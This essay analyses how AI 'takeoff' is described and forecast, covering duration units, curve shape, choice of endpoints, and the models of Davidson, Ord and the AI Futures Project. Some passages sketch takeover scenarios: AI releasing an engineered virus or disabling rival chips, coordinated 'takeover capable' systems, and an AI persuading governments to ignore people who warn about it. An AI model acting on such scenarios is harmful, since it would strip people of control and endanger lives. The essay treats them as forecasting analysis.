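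Naming the unit doesn't rule out giving a number. "A takeoff of about eleven months" does both, and anyone who can give a number should. The unit label alone is for people who can't, and for conversations in which nobody will remember the number.

### Two takeoffs of 24 months

The commenter who raised the one-bit objection also wrote that a good description should characterise AI's capabilities at each point on the curve. No duration can do this, whether given as a unit or a number.

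Two hypothetical takeoffs both last exactly 24 months. In the even one, AI makes the same gain every month. In the late one, it makes 20% of the total gain at a steady rate over the first 23 months and the remaining 80% in the last month.

| Months since the start | Even takeoff: share of the total gain | Late takeoff: share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 5% |
| 12 | 50% | 10% |
| 18 | 75% | 16% |
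| 23 | 96% | 20% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% |

Both takeoffs last exactly 24 months and are years-long under the convention above, but people living through them would have very different experiences. Suppose that after a year they estimate the remaining time by drawing a straight line through the progress so far. In the even takeoff, they correctly get 12 more months. In the late one, they get 103 months, or more than eight and a half years. After 23 months of the late takeoff, they still get 92 months, though only one remains.

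The people in the late takeoff might not agree afterwards that it had lasted two years. Some would say that takeoff was only the last month and that everything before it was ordinary progress. This is partly a dispute about when takeoff started, but the shape of the curve makes it tempting to choose a later start. The even takeoff has no later point that anyone would want to choose.

No duration label will satisfy critics who would rather measure takeoff by how much safety work can be done during it than by clock time. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues that AI may speed up its overseers as well as itself. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do as much work in a seven-day takeoff as they now do in 700 days, and people might keep full control of a transition that lasted only a few days.

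A days-long takeoff might still be controllable if researchers were working much faster, and anyone who treats "days-long" as a synonym for "uncontrollable" ignores that possibility. But the proposal is hard to use as a replacement for calendar time, because nobody knows in advance how much faster people would work, and the speedup would differ between people who write code and people who have to pass a law or build a power station. The forecast "days-long, with researchers working a hundred times as fast" is understandable because "days-long" still refers to ordinary days.

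### Names for the shape

A time unit doesn't describe the shape of a takeoff, so people need a second word for that, and most of Arnold's thread was about which word to choose. He had tried to write the same post three years earlier but never published it, because he got stuck on whether to argue for smooth/sharp or hard/soft. This time he published without deciding and put up a poll. When a commenter told him that anyone who wants to change the vocabulary should pick one option, he answered that worrying about which to pick was what had stopped him before.

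The options in the poll included smooth/sharp, soft/hard, continuous/discontinuous, gradual/abrupt, predictable/unpredictable, long/short and fast/slow. One commenter reported that smooth or gradual versus sharp or abrupt was in the lead. That lead shows little, because the options describe different things. "Long" describes duration, "smooth" describes shape, and "predictable" describes what forecasters know. A voter who preferred "smooth" to "long" might have thought it was the better word or been more interested in shape than duration.

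The commenter who leaned towards "long duration" gave an example that shows why a takeoff's shape doesn't determine its duration. Suppose that developers can reach superintelligence just by training larger models, that a superintelligent model takes 10^34 arithmetic operations to train, and that the first AI to transform the world takes 3 × 10^33, about a third as many. If the largest training runs grow a little more than threefold each year, the two systems arrive a year apart. This path is smooth, because it has no jumps, but it is also short, and it may be a long way off because both figures are enormous.

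*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also calls progress "continuous" if AI improves without sudden jumps, even if the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI is short. So "days-long continuous takeoff" is a coherent description.

The late 24-month takeoff is harder to name. Barnett's catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, quotes Katja Grace's measure of a discontinuity, which is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. At the pace of the first 23 months, the final month's gain would have taken 92 months, so by Grace's measure the discontinuity is more than seven years. A daily chart of the final month might still show a steep but unbroken line, and someone who only asks whether the line is unbroken would call the takeoff continuous. "Sharp" is probably the better word, because it describes the bend and applies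 whether or not the takeoff counts as continuous.

"Smooth" has its own weaknesses. It covers steady growth, exponential growth, and the curves Ord points out that grow faster than exponentially but never approach a vertical asymptote. A smooth path can still be hard to predict if the rate of innovation varies a lot. One commenter thought that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all still sounded like "slow", as if ordinary people would have time to keep track of events and exert control.

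That commenter wanted to name the process instead, and suggested "external" takeoff for progress that runs through the wider economy and "internal" takeoff for self-improvement inside an AI system. Someone replied that these terms were too opinionated about the mechanism, and that people should avoid misleading words without competing to spread words that favour their own agenda. The unit label does well by that standard, because a person who thinks recursive self-improvement is a fantasy and a person who expects it next year can both say "years-long" without conceding anything.

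### Names for the order and the place

A commenter proposed the terms "economic takeoff" and "atomic takeoff" to describe the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky more exactly. In an economic takeoff, AI causes rapid and transformative growth before any AI can take over the world. In an atomic takeoff, an AI does something physically drastic, such as releasing an engineered virus or disabling every computer chip that could run a rival. The commenter thought that both men expected an atomic takeoff eventually, but that they disagreed about whether an economic one would come first. Christiano's answer was "probably" and Yudkowsky's was "maybe".

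These words describe an order of events, which a single time unit can't capture. Someone might expect an economic takeoff lasting years that ends in an atomic one lasting days. If asked for "the" duration of takeoff, that person would give a misleading answer whichever of the two they chose.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has written that he no longer asks whether takeoff will be fast or slow. He prefers to think of a spectrum from concentrated takeoff, inside one organisation in one country, to distributed takeoff, across many organisations and countries. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* quotes him and agrees that the subject is important, but objects that the words are too ambiguous. "Concentrated" might mean that a few companies *develop* all the leading models, that a few companies *provide* them to customers, or that a few people, rather than billions of users, *control*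 what the models do. Development can be more concentrated than provision because developers can license their models to many other firms. According to the essay, development was becoming concentrated and provision was consolidating, while control was still fairly diffuse. One person could therefore correctly call the industry concentrated while another correctly called it decentralised.

A reader replied that the three form a chain in which whoever develops or hosts the models can cut off everyone else, and expected them to do so during takeoff. The essay's author compared the situation to rented cloud servers. Amazon could in principle shut out its customers, but it depends on their money, so in practice the customers decide what runs on the machines. The comparison fits an ordinary year but is weaker for a takeoff, when a company might come to value its computers more for its own research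 than for the rent. The author accepted that people could turn out to be mistaken about who was in control.

"Distributed" takeoff needs to be divided further, and a commenter on Barnett's catalogue distinguishes two kinds. The commenter uses "collective takeoff" for many AI systems advancing together without competing, and "multipolar takeoff" for many systems actively competing, which the commenter considers the most worrying case.

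### Which words go with a unit

| Label | What it describes | Use with a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth/sharp, gradual/abrupt | Shape of the curve | Yes: "a years-long takeoff with a sharp end" |
| Continuous/discontinuous | Whether progress departs from the trend | Yes, unless one jump covers the whole distance and leaves no duration to name |
| Predictable/unpredictable | What forecasters can know | Yes |
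| Economic/atomic | Which of two events comes first | Yes, with one unit for each event |
| Concentrated/distributed | Place | Yes, if the speaker adds whether development, provision or control is meant |
| Long/short, slow/fast | Duration, for most new listeners | No: the unit replaces them |

The table leaves out "soft" and "hard" because people have used them for both place and shape, and adding a unit doesn't show which one the speaker means.

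Two labels can go together, but some combinations are more likely than others. Duration and place, in particular, affect each other. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both will follow the same path. If takeoff lasts five years and ability doubles twice a year, the rival always has half the leader's ability. If takeoff lasts three months, as Ben expects, the leader finishes three months before the rival starts. Planned Obsolescence concludes that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country can probably impose its will on the others. So calling takeoff "months-long" also suggests how concentrated it is likely to be, at least to listeners who know how close the race is.

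## Why a time unit means little without a start and an end

People who agree on the date of every event in a takeoff can still choose different time units for it. In one invented trajectory, AI develops as follows:

- January 2027: AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks.
- January 2029: AI can do all the work of AI research.
- June 2029: AI can do all cognitive tasks.
- September 2029: an AI system reaches superintelligence.
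- 2033: world output doubles within a single year for the first time.

The duration depends on which two of these events a forecaster picks as the start and end. By convention, each label below uses the largest unit that fits into the duration at least twice.

| Start | End | Duration | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 29 months | Years-long |
| AI research fully automated | Superintelligence | 8 months | Months-long |
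| All cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | 3 months | Months-long |
| All cognitive tasks | First one-year doubling of output | About 4 years | Years-long |

The longest of these durations is about sixteen times the shortest. A journalist who asked four forecasters only for a unit could report that experts are evenly split between months and years, even though the four agree on every date.

Agreement between forecasts can be just as misleading as disagreement. Two forecasters who both say "eight months" have made different forecasts if one counts from the automation of AI research and the other from the automation of all cognitive tasks.

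### What each pair of endpoints is for

Tom Davidson's 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He chose this period because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about how quickly AI will go from hugely important but below human level to human level. Bostrom's takeoff begins roughly where Davidson's ends. In the invented trajectory, the 29 months and the 3 months don't overlap, although both men would call their period "takeoff".

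In his definition, Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, so a task that accounts for a twentieth of all pay counts as 5%. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are enough computer chips to run a copy for every worker the AI would replace, so a system that can do half of all tasks has not automated them if the world can run only one copy of it.

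Davidson admits that starting at 20% of cognitive tasks is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world output of roughly $100 trillion, since about half of output pays for human labour. At 100%, he thinks, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal. The interval therefore measures how long people will have AI that is very valuable but can't yet replace them.

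Even with the same start and end percentages, the length of takeoff depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson's median is three years for tasks in the general economy and five years for tasks in AI software and hardware research. The research figure is longer partly because research may be easier to automate. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already do most research tasks, so the research period would have started much earlier.

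A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* cares about the time from AI that triples research labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete, even if it isn't much smarter than they are. During this period human scientists still contribute, but with far more help than ever before. Another commenter noted that some people would start the clock when AI doubles the speed of AI research, and others when AI makes it ten times faster. If the speedup doubles every six months, going from the first threshold to the second takes about 14 months, which is longer than the whole takeoff from automated research to superintelligence in the table.

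The classic interval, from AGI to superintelligence, is for people who want to know how long they will have to study machines roughly equal to them before they face far superior ones. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, objects that both endpoints are "very slippery". She suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

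People already disagree about whether this interval has begun. Planned Obsolescence reported in January 2026 that the commentator Dean Ball had claimed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra and others disagreed. If Ball is right, AGI arrived by January 2026, and the takeoff to superintelligence in the invented trajectory lasts at least 44 months instead of three.

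Similar-sounding definitions can produce very different dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for when all human occupations could be fully automated. These medians are 69 years apart, though either milestone could be called "human-level AI" in conversation.

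For a finance minister, the time from AGI to a transformed economy may matter more than the time from AGI to superintelligence. The first interval indicates how long tax revenue, wages and employment might stay roughly normal after machines can do all the mental work that people do. It depends on factories, power supplies and laws as well as AI.

### From "wakeup" to AI that can take over

The commenter who complained about unclear endpoints proposed an interval designed for governments. It starts at "wakeup", when AI has become capable enough that senior people in government realize AGI and superintelligence are approaching. It ends when there is a set of "takeover capable" AI systems, which coordinate with each other and could take over the world if they wanted to.

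Governments could take unprecedented actions in this period, and those actions could still matter. Before it, the people with the power to act aren't paying attention, and after it they may no longer be able to enforce their decisions.

This interval depends partly on how soon politicians take notice. Suppose that AI becomes takeover-capable in August 2029 in the invented trajectory. If senior officials take notice in June 2027, the takeoff lasts 26 months and is years-long. If they take notice in June 2029, it lasts two months, although the AI systems are the same. A country could lengthen this kind of takeoff without slowing AI, either by noticing sooner or by getting better at fighting rogue AI systems, which would delay the date when those systems could win.

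The commenter admits that both endpoints are vague and depend on who is in government and how capable its institutions are. Many people also believe that AI will never be able to take over, even once it is superintelligent. For them, this interval has a start but no end, so none of the time units applies.

### Milestones in the AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has tried to define milestones precisely enough to model the time between them. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025) assumed that the first milestone would arrive in March 2027 and estimated median dates for the other three.

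| Milestone | Definition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but 30 times as fast and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole of AI research | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human AI researchers | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 |

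"Many copies" means that a company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. "Vastly better" means that the AI's lead over the best professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one, measured in doublings. If the best professional is four times as good as the median (two doublings), the AI has to be sixteen times as good as the best (four doublings).

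The group changed the list in December 2025. It now started from an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't need the superhuman coder's extra speed and numbers. The group also added Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence now had to be vastly better at "virtually all" cognitive tasks rather than "every" one, so a single task on which AI fell short could no longer postpone the end of takeoff indefinitely.

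An easier starting milestone makes takeoff longer, and an easier final milestone makes it shorter, even if expectations about how fast AI will improve stay the same. When the AI Futures Project compared its old and new takeoff models, it measured both from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. Comparing the headline durations would have mixed changes in the forecast with changes in the definition of takeoff.

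The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company never has to make this choice, so the milestone can pass while every engineer still has a job, and outsiders might not notice.

The AI Futures Project had largely stopped using the term "AGI" in its modelling because people define it differently, though it still uses the term loosely. In the charts of its August 2026 update, "AGI" means TED-AI. The group also clarifies in the update that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of its forecasters had been assuming this while its supplementary material implied the opposite.

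That assumption can change a duration as much as the endpoints can. If governments stopped AI research for a year in the middle of the eight-month takeoff above, the takeoff would last 20 months, but a forecast of eight months "as fast as is technically feasible" could still be correct.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

In the invented trajectory, AI becomes superintelligent more than three years before world output first doubles in a year. Capabilities takeoff, the improvement of AI itself, is therefore over long before impact takeoff. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but that either can be faster than the other.

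Impact takeoff is slower than capability takeoff if regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles keep advanced AI out of the economy and people remove them gradually over decades. It is faster if better AI spreads more quickly. Suppose AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks arrives in January 2027 and takes five years to spread through the economy, while AI that can do all of them arrives in June 2029 and takes three. The first reaches its full effect in January 2032 and the second in June 2032. The takeoff between these two milestones therefore lasts years when measured by capability (29 months) but only months when measured by impact (five).

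Impact takeoff can also differ between fields. An army might be able to use new AI much sooner than the building industry, because even a better-designed house needs bricks and land. In Davidson's growth model, if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed, even an infinite amount of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold. He thinks going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might increase output by much less than a factor of two.

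Davidson suspects that impact takeoff matters more than capabilities takeoff, but he finds it harder to forecast because more factors affect it. His model is most reliable for capabilities, and its impact figures leave out various possible delays.

Cotra also prefers to define takeoff by what AI does in the world, because it is hard to explain how "super" a superintelligence is without saying what it can achieve. One of her measures in Planned Obsolescence is progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress these fields will make per calendar year once AI has automated the intellectual work, measured at the pace of human researchers over the past two decades. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and technology leaps ahead only afterward. Her measure captures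 that delay, but it gives a duration only if someone decides whether takeoff starts at two years of progress per year or ten.

Forecasters who mix the two kinds of milestone can even get a negative duration. The commenter interested in research labour cares about one interval that runs from AI's first huge effects on the world, such as much faster economic growth, to very superhuman AI. But they don't expect growth of around 25% a year before very superhuman AI if timelines are short, software alone drives the improvement and no one deliberately slows down. In that case the interval's end comes before its start, which can't be described by a label like "months" or "years".

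### Economic output as a clock

People usually measure impact takeoff by economic output. In his full report, Davidson counts the years from 5% annual growth in world output to 20%, while his summary gives 5% to 30% as an example. Growth of 5% is well above the recent rate of about 3%, so it suggests something unusual is happening, unless the world is just recovering from a war or disaster. He expects people to be struggling to keep up at 20% growth.

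These thresholds are arbitrary too, and Davidson also considers a measure that needs neither a start nor an end. It divides each doubling time of output by the next one. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. This avoids the argument about endpoints, but a ratio is harder to picture and can't be expressed in days, months or years.

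Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic output is a poor way to time takeoff, whatever thresholds are chosen. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks there is a good chance that it will come before economic growth speeds up. Speeding up the world economy requires new products and factories, and AI cheap enough to replace workers in many jobs, but gaining political influence might take just one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. The point of no return might even come without an AI system seizing power, if the system can persuade governments to keep ignoring the people who warn about it.

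Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although the growth of world output only picked up much later. A critic replied that growth was already unusual in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that figures for the most advanced countries are better than world figures, and that the example supported him less than he had thought. His point about different delays doesn't depend on the example, because it would be a coincidence if AI took the same time to transform the economy as to put people past the point of no return.

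People who define takeoff by economic output can reply that statisticians measure output, whereas no one can measure "human-level". Davidson calls growth rates "easily measurable" and admits that his own capability milestones mostly aren't, at least not yet. The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5 supports this reply, because people could use the same model and still disagree about whether it was AGI, and no statistical office could settle it.

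Output is easy to measure, but it isn't much use for timing a takeoff if its growth speeds up only after the event of interest. Suppose that output growth in the invented trajectory first reaches 5% in 2030 and 20% in 2032. Measured by output, the takeoff lasts two years and starts after AI has become superintelligent. If AI became able to take over in August 2029, it would do so before the measured takeoff had begun. Output is therefore a reasonable measure for predicting when living standards will change, but a poor one for predicting how long people can stay in control. Davidson reports measures of both output and capabilities, with more emphasis on capabilities.

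### Why people may date the start only afterwards

In the invented trajectory, AI reaches the 20% milestone in January 2027, but no one can be sure of that at the time. Davidson uses "readily" to allow organisations up to a year to adapt their work, so even those that start immediately may not know until January 2028 whether AI can do the tasks. By then, 12 of the 29 months have passed.

Better measurement would not fully solve the problem, because whether takeoff started in January 2027 depends on what happened later. If AI had stalled at 20% of tasks for thirty years, people would remember 2027 as the year a useful technology arrived. The start of a recession is also identified in hindsight. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007, because it had to wait to see whether the economy had turned.

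After September 2029, people who agreed on every measurement could therefore still have the same dispute as over the late 24-month takeoff. Takeoff lasted 32 months if they count from January 2027, but eight months if they treat everything before AI took over AI research as ordinary progress.

Leaving the start and end undefined also makes it easy for forecasters to claim success. Looking back on the same events, someone who predicted a years-long takeoff can choose January 2027 as the start, and someone who predicted a months-long one can choose January 2029. To rule this out, forecasters have to name the start and end in advance along with the unit, for example "months-long, from fully automated AI research to superintelligence".

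## What forecasts of the duration look like, and whether one unit can carry them

Forecasters who define the start and end of takeoff rarely predict a single duration. In 2023 Tom Davidson gave odds for how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He put about 10% on less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten years.

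These odds are cumulative, so each includes the ones before it. Subtracting gives the share for each stretch of time.

| Duration of takeoff | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 10% |
| 3 months to 1 year | 15% |
| 1 to 3 years | 25% |
| 3 to 10 years | 30% |
| More than 10 years | 20% |

In broader groups, Davidson put 25% on a takeoff of less than a year, 55% on one to ten years, and 20% on longer. The best single label for his forecast would be "years-long", which covers both his median and his largest share. But someone who heard only "Davidson expects a years-long takeoff" would not know that he put 45% on a shorter or longer one. That includes 10% on a takeoff even shorter than the three months in Ben's forecast, which would leave people the least time.

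The 55% also depends on where "years" begins. If a takeoff is named by the largest unit that fits into it at least twice, "years" covers takeoffs of two to twenty years. Davidson gave no figure for two years, but a smooth curve through his other figures puts roughly 40% on a takeoff shorter than that. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, he put 90% on less than twenty years. His forecast then becomes about 40% for months or less, 50% for years and 10% for decades. The share for the shorter units rises from 25% to 40% only because "years" starts later.

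He described his probabilities as "massively in flux", so none of these shares deserves much trust to the nearest five points.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's model of takeoff rests on a familiar formula:

duration ≈ distance / average speed

The distance is how much harder it is to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson measures this in effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much, a distance of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The speed is how many orders of magnitude developers add per year through better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets.

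If people did all the research, developers would at first add about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. This would fall to about 0.4 once they could no longer give their largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At the average rate of about 0.5, covering four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks gives twelve years, and letting AI do some of the research reduces this to five. Davidson then ran the simulation many times, varying the quantities he was unsure about, and got a median of three years. The drop from five to three is partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

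These figures are all in years, but the distance and speed are so uncertain that the unit could change. Davidson found distances from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and might grow a hundredfold. Crossing one order of magnitude would take six months at a hundredfold a year, while crossing eight would take more than eleven years at fivefold.

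One argument for a short distance compares people with chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. Training an AI model three times as large on three times as much data takes roughly ten times as much computing. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human cognitive tasks even with the right training, a tenfold increase in computing might be enough to get from below the start of Davidson's takeoff to its end.

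The history of farming suggests the opposite. Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and Davidson thinks machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then. But machines like the tractor are too limited to be 80% of the way to doing everything. If AI does its first 20% of tasks using methods that are similarly limited, it could still be very far from doing the rest.

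The chimpanzee argument depends on intelligence being a single scale, while the farming argument depends on machines being very good at some tasks and useless at others. AI has so far been uneven in this way, which is evidence for a longer distance. But Davidson's starting point is AI that can readily do a fifth of *all* cognitive work by value, and most of the narrow successes that make AI look uneven fall far short of that.

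According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 when he built it, but computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. With updated data, the model's median date for AGI is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If the faster growth continues through takeoff, it will also shorten the takeoff.

Davidson also considered how his odds would change if AGI were much easier to train than he thought. His median assumption was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. If it took only 10^31, he would put 40% on a takeoff of less than a year, 50% on one to ten years and 10% on longer. "Years-long" would still narrowly be the most likely of the three.

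RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the model's output depends mostly on two of its least certain inputs, how quickly AI automates research and how far that automation can go. The paper also says that nobody has systematically and independently replicated the model.

### How long one generation takes

Davidson's formula treats progress as continuous, but AI systems arrive one after another. Ord argues that this matters a great deal and that modellers have neglected the *generation time*, the time between one AI system and the successor it builds.

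In Section 1's example, takeoff multiplied ability by 1,024, or ten doublings. If each generation is twice as able as the last, takeoff takes ten generations. At three months per generation, it lasts 30 months.

But better AI may also build its successor faster. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, the total is:

3 + 2.1 + 1.47 + … (ten terms) ≈ 9.7 months

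The ten systems are exactly as able as before, but the takeoff is now months-long instead of years-long.

In this second case, even infinitely many generations would fit into ten months, so growth can become infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord credits a similar example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers that run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of the chips' speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and all the doublings are over after four years.

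Ord proves that when improvement comes in generations, a singularity requires ability to grow without limit and generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the generations take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), each is shorter than the last, but the total time still grows without limit.

Nobody can expect generation times to shrink by 30% forever. In the example, the tenth generation takes less than four days and the twentieth about two and a half hours, but training an AI system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Some improvements are much quicker. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such small changes to run out if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, he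 puts developing the successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines on a scale of decades.

If no generation can take less than a month, the ten generations above take 13.6 months instead of 9.7. If the minimum is three months, they take the full 30 months. To fit into two weeks, ten generations would have to average 34 hours each, so people who expect a takeoff to last days must assume either a very fast loop or very few generations.

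A forecast of takeoff's duration needs the gain per generation as well as the length of each generation, because takeoff might need only a few generations. Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth when there is a minimum generation time, but growth can still be extremely fast. If each generation adds the square of the current ability, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. It passes 1,024 in four generations, which take only a year at three months each.

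Ord's own picture of an explosion has several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate, until it levels off as ability approaches some limit. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training. This would help forecasters, because generation time is one of the few inputs to takeoff that a company can measure just by recording dates.

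### Estimates with their endpoints

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast estimated that superintelligence would arrive about 13 months after the superhuman coder. The project's December 2025 model predicts a slower takeoff, but still gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast as the April median.

The main reason for the change concerns research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The group looks at how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help, and how long each doubling of that speedup takes. In the old model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste were improving.

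That difference is enough to change the unit from months to years. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take 9.7 months with a factor of 0.7 and six and a half years with a factor of 1.2. The new model's takeoffs are faster than the second figure suggests, because companies also get more computing power during takeoff. But the factor is very uncertain, and the doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations. The group describes outcomes ranging from "a months-long takeoff" to an explosion that fizzles out until more computing power is available.

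(The 0.7 here applies to *doubling* times, while the 70% in the earlier example applied to generation times. Ord warns against confusing them. If generations always take three months but multiply ability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then 0.75, although no generation is any shorter.)

With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland, one of the model's authors, used his judgment to raise these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making hardware. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also shifted some probability toward faster takeoffs, but he trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. In December 2025, he did not expect much new evidence about takeoff speed within a year,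 and he thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than the values of particular inputs.

Some forecasts describe a speed without saying when takeoff ends. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much progress AI could make by improving its own software on a fixed supply of chips. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates is compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress is. These estimates don't show which unit fits takeoff, because three years of progress might or might not be enough to reach superintelligence. Replying to a comment, one of them agreed that the limits of software efficiency were much more uncertain than the model's range implied, and that a wider range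 would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a similar gap. It forecasts enormous change within a few years but doesn't specify whether the result is superintelligent. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, used eight inputs instead of the AI Futures Project's 33 and made deliberately conservative assumptions. In its median case, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. METR also found that changing a single input of the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That result concerns timelines, but it is a good reason to be cautious about that model's takeoff figures too.

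AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group of machine-learning researchers, asking them to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to say how soon machine intelligence would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years in the 2016 survey, and a 60% chance within thirty years in the 2022 survey. Together, these suggest that a typical researcher puts about half of the probability between two and thirty years, although the answers come from different surveys. These researchers know AI well, but most of them don't study takeoff.

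| Forecast | Start | End | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3, 80% under 10 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 13 months |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
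| AI Futures Project, reported in 2026 | Automated software engineering | AI that dominates top experts | 1.5 years at full speed |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines beat people at every task | Machines vastly better at every profession | 10% within 2 years (2016), 60% within 30 (2022) |

Many of the central estimates lie between one and three years. The boundary between months-long and years-long takeoffs also falls in that range, so a unit label describes these forecasts poorly. "One to three years" is about as short as any label and more informative.

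### Experiments, chips and other things that take time

People who hold the "persistent bottleneck" view expect a longer takeoff, with perhaps a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and development and superintelligence. They think a shortage of hardware, data or theoretical insights could slow progress, or each further improvement could be harder to find. Critics reply that this view underestimates how much AI could speed up research and how well very capable systems could get around obstacles.

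Davidson estimated that AI that does 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3. If new ideas also become 1.3 times as hard to find, progress continues at the same pace as before. The RAND researchers point out that more automation could therefore be necessary just to keep AI improving at its current rate, rather than a sign that takeoff has begun.

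A more specific argument concerns experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent system can choose better experiments, but still has to wait for the results. In Luuk's model, the chance of choosing an experiment that works is:

chance = b + (1 − b) × r

Here b is the system's intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the share of the available experiments that would work. A system with b = 0 picks at random, and one with b = 1 always picks an experiment that would work if there is one. If one experiment in ten would work, a system with b = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with b = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. If almost no experiments would work, the first is close to nine times as fast (0.9 / 0.1), which is the upper limit.

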